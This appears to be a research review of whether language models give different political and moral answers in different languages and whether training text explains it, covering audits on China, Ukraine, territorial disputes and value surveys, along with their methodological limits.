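(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance score is 0.5. A score of 1 means every document that takes a position supports the policy, and −1 means every one opposes it.

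The models' stances are based on their answers to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one on free childcare. Each statement appeared in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, with 12 instructions. The models answered each of these 72 versions 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Varying the wording matters because a model may agree with almost anything if the phrasing encourages it. Such a model would score near zero here because it would agree with a statement and its opposite equally often.

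Overall, the models favoured expanded welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed restrictive migration policy. Before post-training, OLMo 3 already leaned the same way and its stances matched those in its pretraining text, though its answers were less consistent. Ceron and colleagues infer that the link between text and answers forms during pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) instead attributes geopolitical bias to post-training. Both conclusions can be true, because a model could learn its position on childcare from web text and its tendency to side with one country in a conflict from later training.

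The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Each rests on only eight points, and the four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model that matches its own corpus will also match others it never trained on. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model's correlation with the second must be at least 0.77. A match between a model and its own corpus therefore cannot show that the corpus produced the model's stances. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations that do not establish what would happen if someone changed the data.

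*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines C4, an English web corpus that Google made before the multilingual mC4. Ceron and colleagues say the paper covers a narrower range of politics than their own study because it used keywords on very specific topics.

The skew in English text affects how to read comparisons between languages. Suppose a judge gives a model's Chinese answer about Xi Jinping 7 out of 10 for favourability and its English answer 5. Chinese state media may have raised the first score, or critical English-language journalism may have lowered the second. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both discuss relations with China, but counts of these documents do not measure how English text portrays foreign governments. The counts do show that English is not a neutral baseline for comparing other languages.

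Waight and colleagues' training experiment avoids this problem because it compares answers in the same language from copies of the same model. Outsiders have no copy of a commercial model trained without the text in question, so when they compare its Chinese and English answers, they have to use the English answers as the baseline.

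## Do widely used models give different political answers in different languages?

Widely used models usually give different answers in different languages when the question concerns a government, a war or a disputed border. Results on domestic policy are mixed, and some current models answer almost identically in every language. The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers ask a finished model the same question in two or more languages and compare the answers. Unlike the training experiments, audits cover the models people use. But audits can only show whether answers differ, so finding the cause requires other evidence.

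### Chinese and English

Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, made one of the first systematic comparisons. They asked GPT-3.5, in English and simplified Chinese, 533 political questions, half about China and half about the United States. Most of the topics, such as inequality and discrimination, came from the human rights reports that each government publishes about the other. They also asked 184 natural science questions to measure how often answers in the two languages disagree for reasons unrelated to politics.

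The two researchers read every pair of answers and judged that the contents agreed for 85.3% of the science questions but only 72.6% of the questions about China. The model made plain mistakes in science, especially in Chinese, and similar mistakes probably explain part of the disagreement about China. But mistakes should not make either language's answers consistently more favourable to China, and the Chinese answer was more favourable in 58 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about the country. For example, when asked whether children with rural household registration can attend urban public schools, the model answered in Chinese that they have equal rights and in English that the registration system excludes them. Among the 45 inconsistent pairs about the United States, the English answer was more favourable to the country in only 22.

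Zhou and Zhang also trained a classifier to score each answer's tone as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive). Answers about American problems averaged nearly the same in both languages, −0.33 in English and −0.32 in Chinese. Answers about Chinese problems averaged −0.56 in English and −0.16 in Chinese. If −0.33 is the normal tone for awkward questions, the English answers about China were 0.23 points more negative than normal and the Chinese ones 0.17 points less negative, so more than half of the gap would come from the English answers. This comparison is rough, because the accusations against the two countries may not be equally serious. But Zhou and Zhang also suspect that both censorship in China and talk of a "China threat" in Western politics contribute to the gap.

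Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison in a preregistered study with human raters who did not know which language an answer came from. They put 70 questions about China and 191 on other subjects to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They then translated every answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language. The assistants chose the answer that reflected more positively on the country, leader or institution in question. An average of 75.3% chose the answer to the Chinese prompt for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for the other questions, which is about what random choice would produce.

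Every pair contained one original answer and one translation, and a stiff translation might sound less warm, so the team showed some pairs in English and others in Chinese, at random. The answer to the Chinese prompt was the translated one only in the English pairs, so a general dislike of translated text should largely cancel out.

To cover more models, the team replaced the raters with a model judge like the one in the training experiment. The judge chose the answer to the Chinese prompt on 68.8% of the China questions for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The effect was more consistent in the larger model from each company.

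Questions about other countries help rule out the possibility that Chinese answers are simply more polite. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. For Russia and North Korea, the judge preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. Both governments are on fairly good terms with China's, so Chinese web text may be less critical of them than English text is.

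Researchers' questions may differ from those users ask, so the team also examined Chinese political queries in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In half the queries, users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work. In another 30% they sought information or opinions, and in 18.4% they wanted help with proofreading, translation or summaries. Any slant can therefore end up in essays and documents that users pass on as their own.

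The team then repeated the audit with 822 WildChat prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and 130 similar questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. These audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated the main comparison with current models for their companion website. All of them still portray China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

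### Thirty-seven countries

If government control of the media causes this pattern, it should appear in other countries where the government controls the press and be weak or absent where the press is free. Waight and colleagues tested this prediction in the 37 language-exclusive countries, each of which is home to most of the world's speakers of its national language. They adapted their questions about leaders, institutions and the country as a whole to each country, which gave about 134 questions per country. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus each question in English and in the national language.

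A country's score is the percentage of questions on which the judge found the national-language answer more favourable to that country. If the Vietnamese answer was more favourable on 94 of 134 questions about Vietnam, the score would be 70%. A score of 50% means the language made no consistent difference. The team plotted the scores against the World Press Freedom Index of Reporters Without Borders, an organisation that campaigns for journalists. The index runs from 0 to 100, and a higher value means a freer press.

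Scores fell as press freedom rose. In the countries with the freest media, the two Claude models scored close to 50%, while the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language than in English. The team connects this to earlier research finding that competition between news outlets can create demand for negative news. A free press may therefore make a government look worse in its own language than in English.

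English is not a neutral baseline, so the team replaced it with Spanish and then Chinese, and the pattern held both times. Chinese is probably the more useful check, because Spanish-language news about Central Asia may rely on many of the same Western agencies as English-language news.

As another check, the team asked each model about two "placebo countries", the United States and China, in all the national languages. If models were simply more polite in Turkmen or Tajik than in Swedish, their answers about these two countries would also vary with press freedom where the language is spoken. They did not, so the trend is specific to questions about the speakers' own country. The result also held with other measures of press freedom and with a different model as judge.

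For the companion website, the team repeated the comparison with current models in 38 countries. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers tended to be in its national language relative to English (correlation −0.89). Differences in press freedom statistically account for about 79% of the variation between countries. That is a very close fit for political data, but the correlation measures how consistent the pattern is, not how favourable the answers are.

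Press freedom is correlated with wealth and the amount of text on the web, among other things. For example, Norway and Sweden have a free press and plenty of web text, while Tajikistan and Turkmenistan have neither. The placebo check makes a general effect of scarce text unlikely, but a comparison of 38 countries cannot separate the effect of state media from the effects of censorship, self-censorship or ordinary national pride.

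The team also ran a smaller study of public health advice on vaccines, using 41 different vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries. They conclude that institutions other than governments can influence models too, and that the effect again depends on how specific a language is to one country. Differences between languages may be helpful here, since a parent who asks in Danish probably wants the Danish schedule.

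### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

The comparison that covers the most languages is limited to one subject, Russia's war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war, arranged in ten pairs of one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement is that NATO's expansion is to blame for the war, and the pro-Ukrainian one is that Russia's expansionist foreign policy is to blame. Each model scored every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

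Chupilkin summarises each language in a single number:

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance can range from −100 to 100, and a negative number means more agreement with Ukraine's side. In a hypothetical case, average agreement of 10 with the pro-Russian statements and 80 with the pro-Ukrainian ones would give a balance of −70. The actual balance was −70.49 in Ukrainian and −44.97 in Russian, a gap of 25.52 points.

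The models leaned towards Ukraine overall in every language, including Russian. The lean was strongest in Ukrainian (−70.49) and weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic (−27.31). The score was −53.87 in Swedish and −42.72 in simplified Chinese, which was slightly closer to Russia's side than Russian was.

To compare countries, Chupilkin averaged the balances of each country's official languages. The mean over 197 countries and territories was −47.92, with a standard deviation of 4.72. Russian is less than one standard deviation from that mean, while Ukrainian is almost five away in the opposite direction. The gap between Russian and Ukrainian therefore comes mostly from unusually pro-Ukrainian answers in Ukrainian.

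Chupilkin then compared the country scores with three outside measures.

| Outside measure | Countries | Correlation with the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.57 |
| Lack of support for Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–2023 | 183 | 0.38 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.71 |

All three correlations have the expected sign. Where the models' answers are closer to Russia's side, the public tends to view Russia more favourably, and the government tends to support Ukraine less at the UN and give it less aid. The correlation with UN votes is weak, at 0.38, and accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

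Chupilkin's ranges for these correlations allow for chance in the choice of statements and in the models' answers, but they treat the countries as fixed. For public opinion, the published range is 0.44 to 0.62, while a standard calculation that treats the 35 countries as a sample gives about 0.29 to 0.76. Many countries also share English, French, Spanish or Arabic and so have similar scores. When Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages, all three correlations became slightly stronger.

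Pairing statements removes one common source of error. If a model agrees more readily with everything in Thai than in Danish, both averages rise and the balance stays the same. Pairing does not help when a model understands a language poorly. Suppose a model's averages are 10 and 80 in a language it knows well, for a balance of −70. In another language, it cannot understand a fifth of the statements and scores those at 50. The averages become 18 and 74, and the balance shrinks to −56. The answers then seem closer to Russia's side, although no pro-Russian text has influenced them.

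Poor understanding of the language could explain the result for Sango, which has very little text on the web, and why the Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning country score, −38.25. Chupilkin connects that score with the country's military ties to Russia. But if the score is the average of Sango and French, the country's two official languages, the French answers alone would average about −49, close to the world mean. The study reports no test of how well the models understand each language. Poor understanding is a less likely explanation for the results for Chinese, which has far more text, and for the comparison of aid donors, most of which are wealthy countries with well-documented languages.

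Chupilkin suggests that both sides' wartime messages may have entered the training text in many languages, but adds that the study did not trace any there. The correlation with public opinion also fits a simpler explanation, that the models reflect what ordinary people and newspapers write in each language.

### Disputed territories

Territorial disputes make contradictions easy to spot because two countries cannot both own the same land. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) used them to build the BorderLines test in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. The test covers 251 territories from Wikipedia's list of current disputes and has 726 questions in 49 languages. It asks which claimant each territory belongs to, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco, in each claimant's main language and in English.

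The test compares answers in the language of the country that controls a territory with answers in the other claimants' languages. If *C* is the percentage of answers in the controlling country's language that name that country, and *N* is the percentage in the other claimants' languages, the bias is

100 × (*C* − *N*) / *N*

A model that names the same country in every language has a bias of 0. The researchers also added instructions to answer as a UN peacekeeper or as a citizen of the country whose language the question used. The results are for an early version of GPT-4.

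| Added instruction | *C* | *N* | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2 |
| Answer as a citizen | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8 |

Language alone made a difference of about 14 percentage points. Adding one sentence could halve the bias or raise it by more than half, so the answers seem to depend on cues about the user as well as on what the model has stored about a territory. Among older open models, post-training was associated with much lower bias. A seven-billion-parameter version of BLOOM had a bias of 94.2, compared with 37.1 for a version further trained to follow instructions.

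The individual cases are less uniform than the averages. GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian, with a note about the international position each time. It assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. For Taiwan, it named the Republic of China, Taiwan's own government, in both simplified and traditional characters. When asked to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it named Ukraine in both languages for Crimea, but its answers on the Golan Heights and Taiwan differed by language.

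Part of the difficulty is that "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" can mean either "who controls it?" or "whose is it under international law?", and these have different answers. A model that answered one of these questions in Russian and the other in Ukrainian would seem biased even if it had the same factual information in both languages. The question also offers no option for "disputed".

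Later tests produced different results on how much the language matters. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) put questions in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English to four small open models, each trained mainly on one of those languages. According to the summary in *We're Cooked!* (2026), the models adapted to the language of the question on matters of fact, but the culture of their training text mattered more on political disputes. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when its prompts about rival countries were in Russian, French or Chinese instead of English.

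On Taiwan's sovereignty, the language that brings answers closer to Beijing's position varies by model. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) gave 17 models scores out of ten for their answers on the subject, with low scores for answers closer to Beijing's position. Several Western models scored lower in Chinese than in English, as the audits of opinions about China would suggest. Three models from Chinese companies scored lower in English, including Qwen, which scored 3 in Chinese and 2 in English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject, and a one-point difference is small. But the pattern resembles China Media Project's finding that Qwen was more likely to repeat the official line in English.

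### Domestic policy

Models do not always change their politics with the language, as a test using Swiss ballot questions shows. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models to vote yes or no on the questions in Switzerland's four national languages. The table gives the results for five of them. Its last column counts the votes on which a model gave the same answer in every language, leaving out refusals.

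| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Grok | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| Llama | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4's consistency is impressive because it voted yes about half the time, so it could not have matched its own answers so often by luck. Grok's consistency means less because it rejected nearly everything. A model that voted at random with Grok's rates would still give the same answer in all four languages about 61% of the time. Mistral's yes rate rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. If refusals count as no, the Romansh figure drops to about 48%.

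The Swiss test is consistent with the results about governments, because all four languages belong to one democratic state and no government has an obvious reason to slant the Romansh web on a pension reform. The test shows that a capable model can keep the same position through translation, even into a language with little text. Translation errors alone are thus unlikely to explain the large differences in current models' answers about China.

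Yes-or-no answers can also miss differences of degree. Wang (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. Some passages argued for a position, some argued against it, and some were meant to be neutral. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shared much of the pattern. The average of the other ten models predicted each model's profile across languages and topics with a mean correlation of 0.61.

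One would expect a shared pattern if the models learned from similar web text in each language. The pattern would also appear if a language's grammar or vocabulary affected the numbers in ways unrelated to politics, because this would affect every model writing in that language. Wang set the scale separately for each model, language and topic, using the model's own arguments for and against. This should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

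Many other studies use questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which places people on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. Scores from short questionnaires can vary a lot by chance. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which used 62 statements per language, the average stance score was −1.10 in English (95% range −2.07 to −0.04) and −0.15 in French (−1.11 to 0.79). These ranges overlap widely. The scores for Persian (−2.17) and Amharic (1.18) are far enough apart that chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But ranking all the languages by score would mean treating many small, uncertain differences as real.

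### Translation, agreement and judges

Translation can change a question before it reaches the model. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation may reverse a statement's stance and may treat some parties' language less fairly than others'. Chupilkin relied on automatic translation and automatic checks for all 112 languages, and acknowledges that these do not prove the statements have the same meaning. BorderLines uses one translated question template per language, with the place names filled in afterward. This kept the wording constant across disputes, but it could produce bad grammar in languages whose nouns change their endings.

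Even a well-translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing in each language. A statement about "the state" or "liberal" values carries different associations in French and American politics, so the same answer may imply a different position. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. If the questionnaire measures different things in different languages, some apparent changes in a model's ideology come from the questionnaire.

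*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models in 14 languages and found that the language often moved a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political compass. But a model playing a left-wing libertarian generally stayed closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one in every language. The models seem to use the same political map in each language, with slight shifts in position. The paper therefore treats language as a factor in measurement, not as proof that models reason differently in each culture.

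Models forced to choose may also tend to agree with any statement. To counter this, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, ask every question in two opposite forms, much as Ceron and colleagues did. One statement is that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The reverse form swaps "preserve" and "undermine". Agreeing with the first scores +1 (towards the American side) and agreeing with the second scores −1 (towards the Chinese side), so a model that agrees with both averages zero. Strong agreement counts double, so the scale runs from −2 to +2.

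Mistral agreed more readily than any other model, but its average was almost neutral, at 0.05. Qwen's answers depended just as much on the form of the question, yet it averaged −0.73, a clear lean towards China. A test with only one form of each question could easily have confused the two.

All 11 models still leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English after yes-saying was removed. The group, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested fairly recent models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The shift averaged 0.84 points and ranged from 0.49 to 1.32. The researchers repeated the test in Portuguese to see whether any foreign language would have this effect, and the shift was only 0.12. Together with the human ratings of Waight and colleagues, this is the best evidence that the difference between Chinese and English is real. However, the test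 covers just seven topics, each with one question and its reverse, so a loaded term in one Mandarin translation could affect a seventh of the data.

Forced choices also differ from what users normally see. A model that has to pick "agree" or "disagree" cannot qualify its answer, while a chatbot normally writes several paragraphs with arguments on both sides. Free answers are more realistic, but they have to be scored, and when there are thousands of them, researchers usually use another language model to do it.

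A judge may share the bias it is supposed to measure. If GPT-4o learned from the same Chinese web text as the model it judges, it may rate official phrases as neutral and underestimate how favourable an answer is. Waight and colleagues checked their Chinese results against a random sample of pairs labelled by three research assistants, and used the disagreements to correct the judge's totals. The corrected figures were close to the originals. Guey and colleagues needed a judge for less than 8% of their answers. On 150 answers chosen for their difficulty, a human gave the same label as the judge in 82.7% of cases and put the answer on the opposite side in only 4.7%.

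These checks cover Chinese and English, where good human raters are easy to find. The judge could be weak in Tajik or Turkmen. The cross-country study reduces this risk by having the judge read each pair once in English and once in the national language, and the results hold when the language of the pairs changes. But translating into English reintroduces the risk of translation errors, and measuring their size would require native speakers of all 37 languages.

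## Do moral judgements also differ by language, and does web text explain it?

Models give different moral answers in different languages, but these differences seldom match the differences between the languages' speakers. Whatever the language, the answers tend to be closest to the values of a few wealthy countries. Web text may explain some of this, but the evidence so far comes from word counts and text matches, not training experiments.

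Moral judgements here are a model's answers about what is wrong and what people owe to their families or to strangers. They are harder to trace to a source than praise for a government, because they can come from religious sites, advice columns, fiction and forum arguments as well as news. But large surveys record moral views in many countries, so researchers can check whether a model's Turkish answers resemble those of people in Turkey or only differ from its English ones.

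Most studies borrow their questions from psychology and sociology. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The World Values Survey asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, politics and whether abortion can be justified. The Hofstede Values Survey Module, which grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company, uses 24 questions to produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. Other studies give the model dilemmas and ask it to judge an action or choose between two.

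### Self and group in Chinese and English

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological tests in Chinese and English. Some measured social orientation, which is independent in people who put individual goals first and interdependent in people who put relationships and the group first. Others measured cognitive style, which is analytic in people who focus on separate objects and formal rules and holistic in those who focus on context. Only social orientation is close to morality, because it concerns what people owe to those around them.

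GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese than in English, and Lu and colleagues found the same tendencies in Baidu's model ERNIE. MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu teaches, says the Chinese and English patterns reflect values common in China and the United States respectively. The answers therefore shift in the direction expected from each language's speakers, but those in Chinese could still be far from Chinese people's views.

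Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that the result generalizes. They object that the original study tested only two models, used few questions per task, and did not release its questions. They wrote their own set of 30 to 60 questions per experiment in each language and tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Language had no significant overall effect in any of the four main experiments. Individual models showed an effect in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and experiment, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but no model showed an effect in more than two experiments.

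Sun and Wang's results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model and the task, but they don't decisively refute the original study. In one experiment, Sun and Wang told the models in both languages to answer as an "average Chinese person", which could remove the difference they were looking for. They also asked for a reason with every answer, which the original study had not done.

A model's country of origin is no better a guide. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compares Chinese-built models with others and reports that, on one sorting task, the Chinese models showed the opposite of the well-documented East Asian preference for grouping things by their relationships, such as a cow with grass instead of with a chicken.

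### Do the answers match the speakers?

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison with human answers. It collected 332,640 answers by putting 39 questions from the World Values Survey and the 24 Hofstede questions to ten models in 11 languages. Each language stood for one country, such as Arabic for Egypt and Portuguese for Brazil. Fluent speakers checked the translations, but even the survey's official versions differ in places. For example, "having casual sex" in the English version became sex outside marriage in the Arabic one.

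In their main tests, the researchers told the models to answer from a human perspective, because otherwise the models sometimes answered as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure "very important" and at other times "not at all important", explaining that an AI does not need it.

For each question, the researchers compared people's average answers in the 11 countries with a model's average answers in the 11 languages. A correlation of 1 means that the model's answers rise and fall across languages exactly as people's answers do across countries. Across 23 questions from the World Values Survey, the average correlation was only 0.23 when the language alone changed. It was 0.44 when the questions were in English with an instruction to answer as, for example, a Russian person, and 0.38 when the local language and the instruction were combined. The three methods ranked in the same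 order for all ten models.

Changing the language moved the models' answers about as much as adding the instruction did, but the changes had little to do with how people's answers differ between countries. On some subjects, the models' answers hardly moved. People's answers varied more between the surveyed countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable than on any other question in the set, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.59. The coefficient for the models' answers across languages was 0.10. For abortion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.07.

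Rigouts Terryn and Bulté then correlated each model's answers to all 23 questions in a given language with the average answers of people in each country. The table shows these correlations for ten of the languages, averaged over the models, when the prompts gave no instruction about nationality.

| Language of the questions | Country paired with it | Correlation with that country's people | Correlation with people in Germany |
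|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Russia | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | India | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Turkish | Turkey | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Persian | Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Portuguese | Brazil | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Chinese | China | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Japanese | Japan | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| English | United States | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.83 |

When answering in Russian, the models resembled Germans far more than Russians. The result was much the same when they were compared with Americans, the Dutch and the Japanese, since people in these three countries and Germany answer the survey in similar ways. Models from American, French and Chinese companies all showed the pattern. Their answers were fairly neutral on most subjects but progressive on some, such as social tolerance.

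The survey left out questions about homosexuality, sex before marriage, casual sex and prostitution in Egypt, and about the last two in Iran, so the comparison has gaps where it would be most interesting. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Explicitly instructing the models to answer from a particular perspective helped in some cases but not in others. When they answered in English from the perspective paired with Egypt, the correlation with Egyptians rose from 0.26 to 0.48, and the correlation with Germans fell from 0.69 to 0.39. For India, the correlation with Indians fell slightly to 0.20, and the correlation with Germans stayed at 0.67.

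Other work supports the finding that naming a country has more effect than switching languages. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five GPT models, when questioned in English, expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It also reports that simple changes to the prompt could reproduce meaningful cultural differences. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found that models often default to English-centred answers in other languages, but give more local ones when the prompt states the cultural context. The models therefore have local knowledge that asking in the local language does not reliably bring out.

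Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), changing the country named in the prompt from the United States to China raised the images' average score for power distance (acceptance of inequality in power) by 0.31 with English prompts and 0.28 with Chinese ones. Switching the prompt's language changed no value dimension's score by more than 0.09.

The poor match with speakers does not rule out web text as a cause. The people who write a country's web pages are not a representative sample of its population, so a model could reproduce their views perfectly and still not match a national survey. To test whether web text is the cause, researchers would have to compare the models' answers with the text itself.

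### Earlier models and moral dilemmas

The mismatch existed before chatbots. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) studied five single-language models and XLM-R, a multilingual model that represents text as numbers but does not chat. They inserted verbs with good or bad associations into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction in which the models' representations of these questions differed most. They used a sentence's position along that direction as its moral score, from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good).

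The models' scores for simple phrases agreed well with human ratings in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. But when Hämmerl and colleagues scored simplified statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, none of the models reproduced the average human pattern in the countries they compared. The human data were also imperfect, since most came from universities, and people within one country often differed more than the country averages did.

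Some differences between languages were misreadings. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. The German-only model gave it −0.61. A study that counted only differences from English would have recorded this mistake as a difference in values.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found similar results with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. The models' preferences varied by language and differed, sometimes strongly, from human preferences.

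In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages on four sets of dilemmas. The creators of one set, UniMoral, had collected human judgements separately in each language, so the models' answers could be compared with those of people judging in the same language. The models agreed most with the English-language judges. On a scale where 1 means always agreeing with the majority of judges in that language, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

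The low scores may reflect weak language skills more than foreign values. The Hindi score is no better than a model would get by always giving the same answer, which is about 0.33 on this measure if the task has two possible answers and each is right half the time.

Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its judgements. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs consequences, was most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was most common. The language therefore changed the verdicts more than it changed the kind of argument. The verdicts also did not consistently follow the speakers' values. On the native dilemmas, the weight human judges gave to care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

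### Western content in Arabic text

Arabic is the best case for checking model behaviour against the training text. For *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 20,368 Arab and Western names of people, dishes, drinks, places and other things. They also collected 628 Arabic contexts from Twitter, each with a blank where a name belongs. The title refers to models that suggested alcoholic drinks when an Arabic sentence had just mentioned Islamic prayer.

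For each blank, the researchers compared every Arab name in a sample with every Western one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the Western name a higher probability. It should be close to zero in contexts that clearly call for an Arab name, but the models scored between about 40% and 65%. Since 50% means no preference, I take this more as evidence that the models largely ignored the Arab context than that they strongly favoured Western names.

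Models trained only on Arabic made the same mistake, though most multilingual ones did worse. Arabic text is not always about Arab subjects, so Naous and colleagues examined six Arabic corpora. They trained a simple model on each corpus and gave it the same test. The model predicts a word from the previous three by counting how often the sequence occurs. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-centred corpus, followed by international news and then the Arabic part of the web corpus OSCAR. Two collections of local news and a collection of tweets were the least Western-centred.

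Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's result mostly to its many articles on Western subjects. They suggest that machine translation from languages such as English explains the result for the crawled pages. Both explanations matter for other national web corpora. Developers often treat Wikipedia as high-quality text and give it extra weight, as the builders of GPT-SW3 did in Swedish, and this weighting could make a corpus less local.

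The tweets had an advantage because the test sentences also came from Twitter. A bigger limitation is that the simple models used only three words of context, so their scores show which names are common in a corpus but don't measure its moral views. A corpus could mention lasagne more often than Arab dishes and still express conservative views about marriage.

More Arab content may not be enough to solve the problem, either. In a follow-up, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out names from matching Arabic and English texts. In the Arabic texts, Llama 3.3 found 80.7% of the Arab place names and 95.6% of the Western ones, but it found at least 98% of both in the English texts. Accuracy in Arabic fell for names that occur more than a million times in mC4, because many of them are also ordinary words. For example, "makloube" is the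 name of a dish but also means "flipped".

### Tracing answers to training documents

A few studies have linked a model's cultural or moral answers to its training text. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had the open model OLMo-7B write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model gave more specific items that it had memorised for cultures that appear often in the training data, and none for some rare cultures. It also favoured extremely common items whatever the culture. This is good evidence that frequency in a corpus affects what a model associates with a culture, but the study did not test moral judgements.

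Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, a larger open model from the same family, for word-for-word matches with passages in the model's moral answers. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers overlapped with the matching training passages. Answers that agreed with the human judges overlapped no more than those that disagreed, so the model was not simply repeating moral verdicts from its training data.

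The sources differed by language. More than 90% of the documents found for English answers came from one large web crawl, compared with 18% for Russian answers. Among documents with a web address, 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. These language matches are weak evidence that each language's web shapes its own answers, because a search for an exact Chinese phrase will mostly find Chinese documents, whatever produced the judgement. Farid and colleagues also say that the matches do not show that a document caused an answer.

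Claims about particular kinds of site are weaker still. In *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, BehnamGhader (2022) hypothesised that text written by ordinary users might explain why Greek and Persian models showed more religious and ethnic bias than an English one. These studies also do not test the small languages in which Bible sites supply most of the documents, although religious text seems more likely to affect moral answers than political ones.

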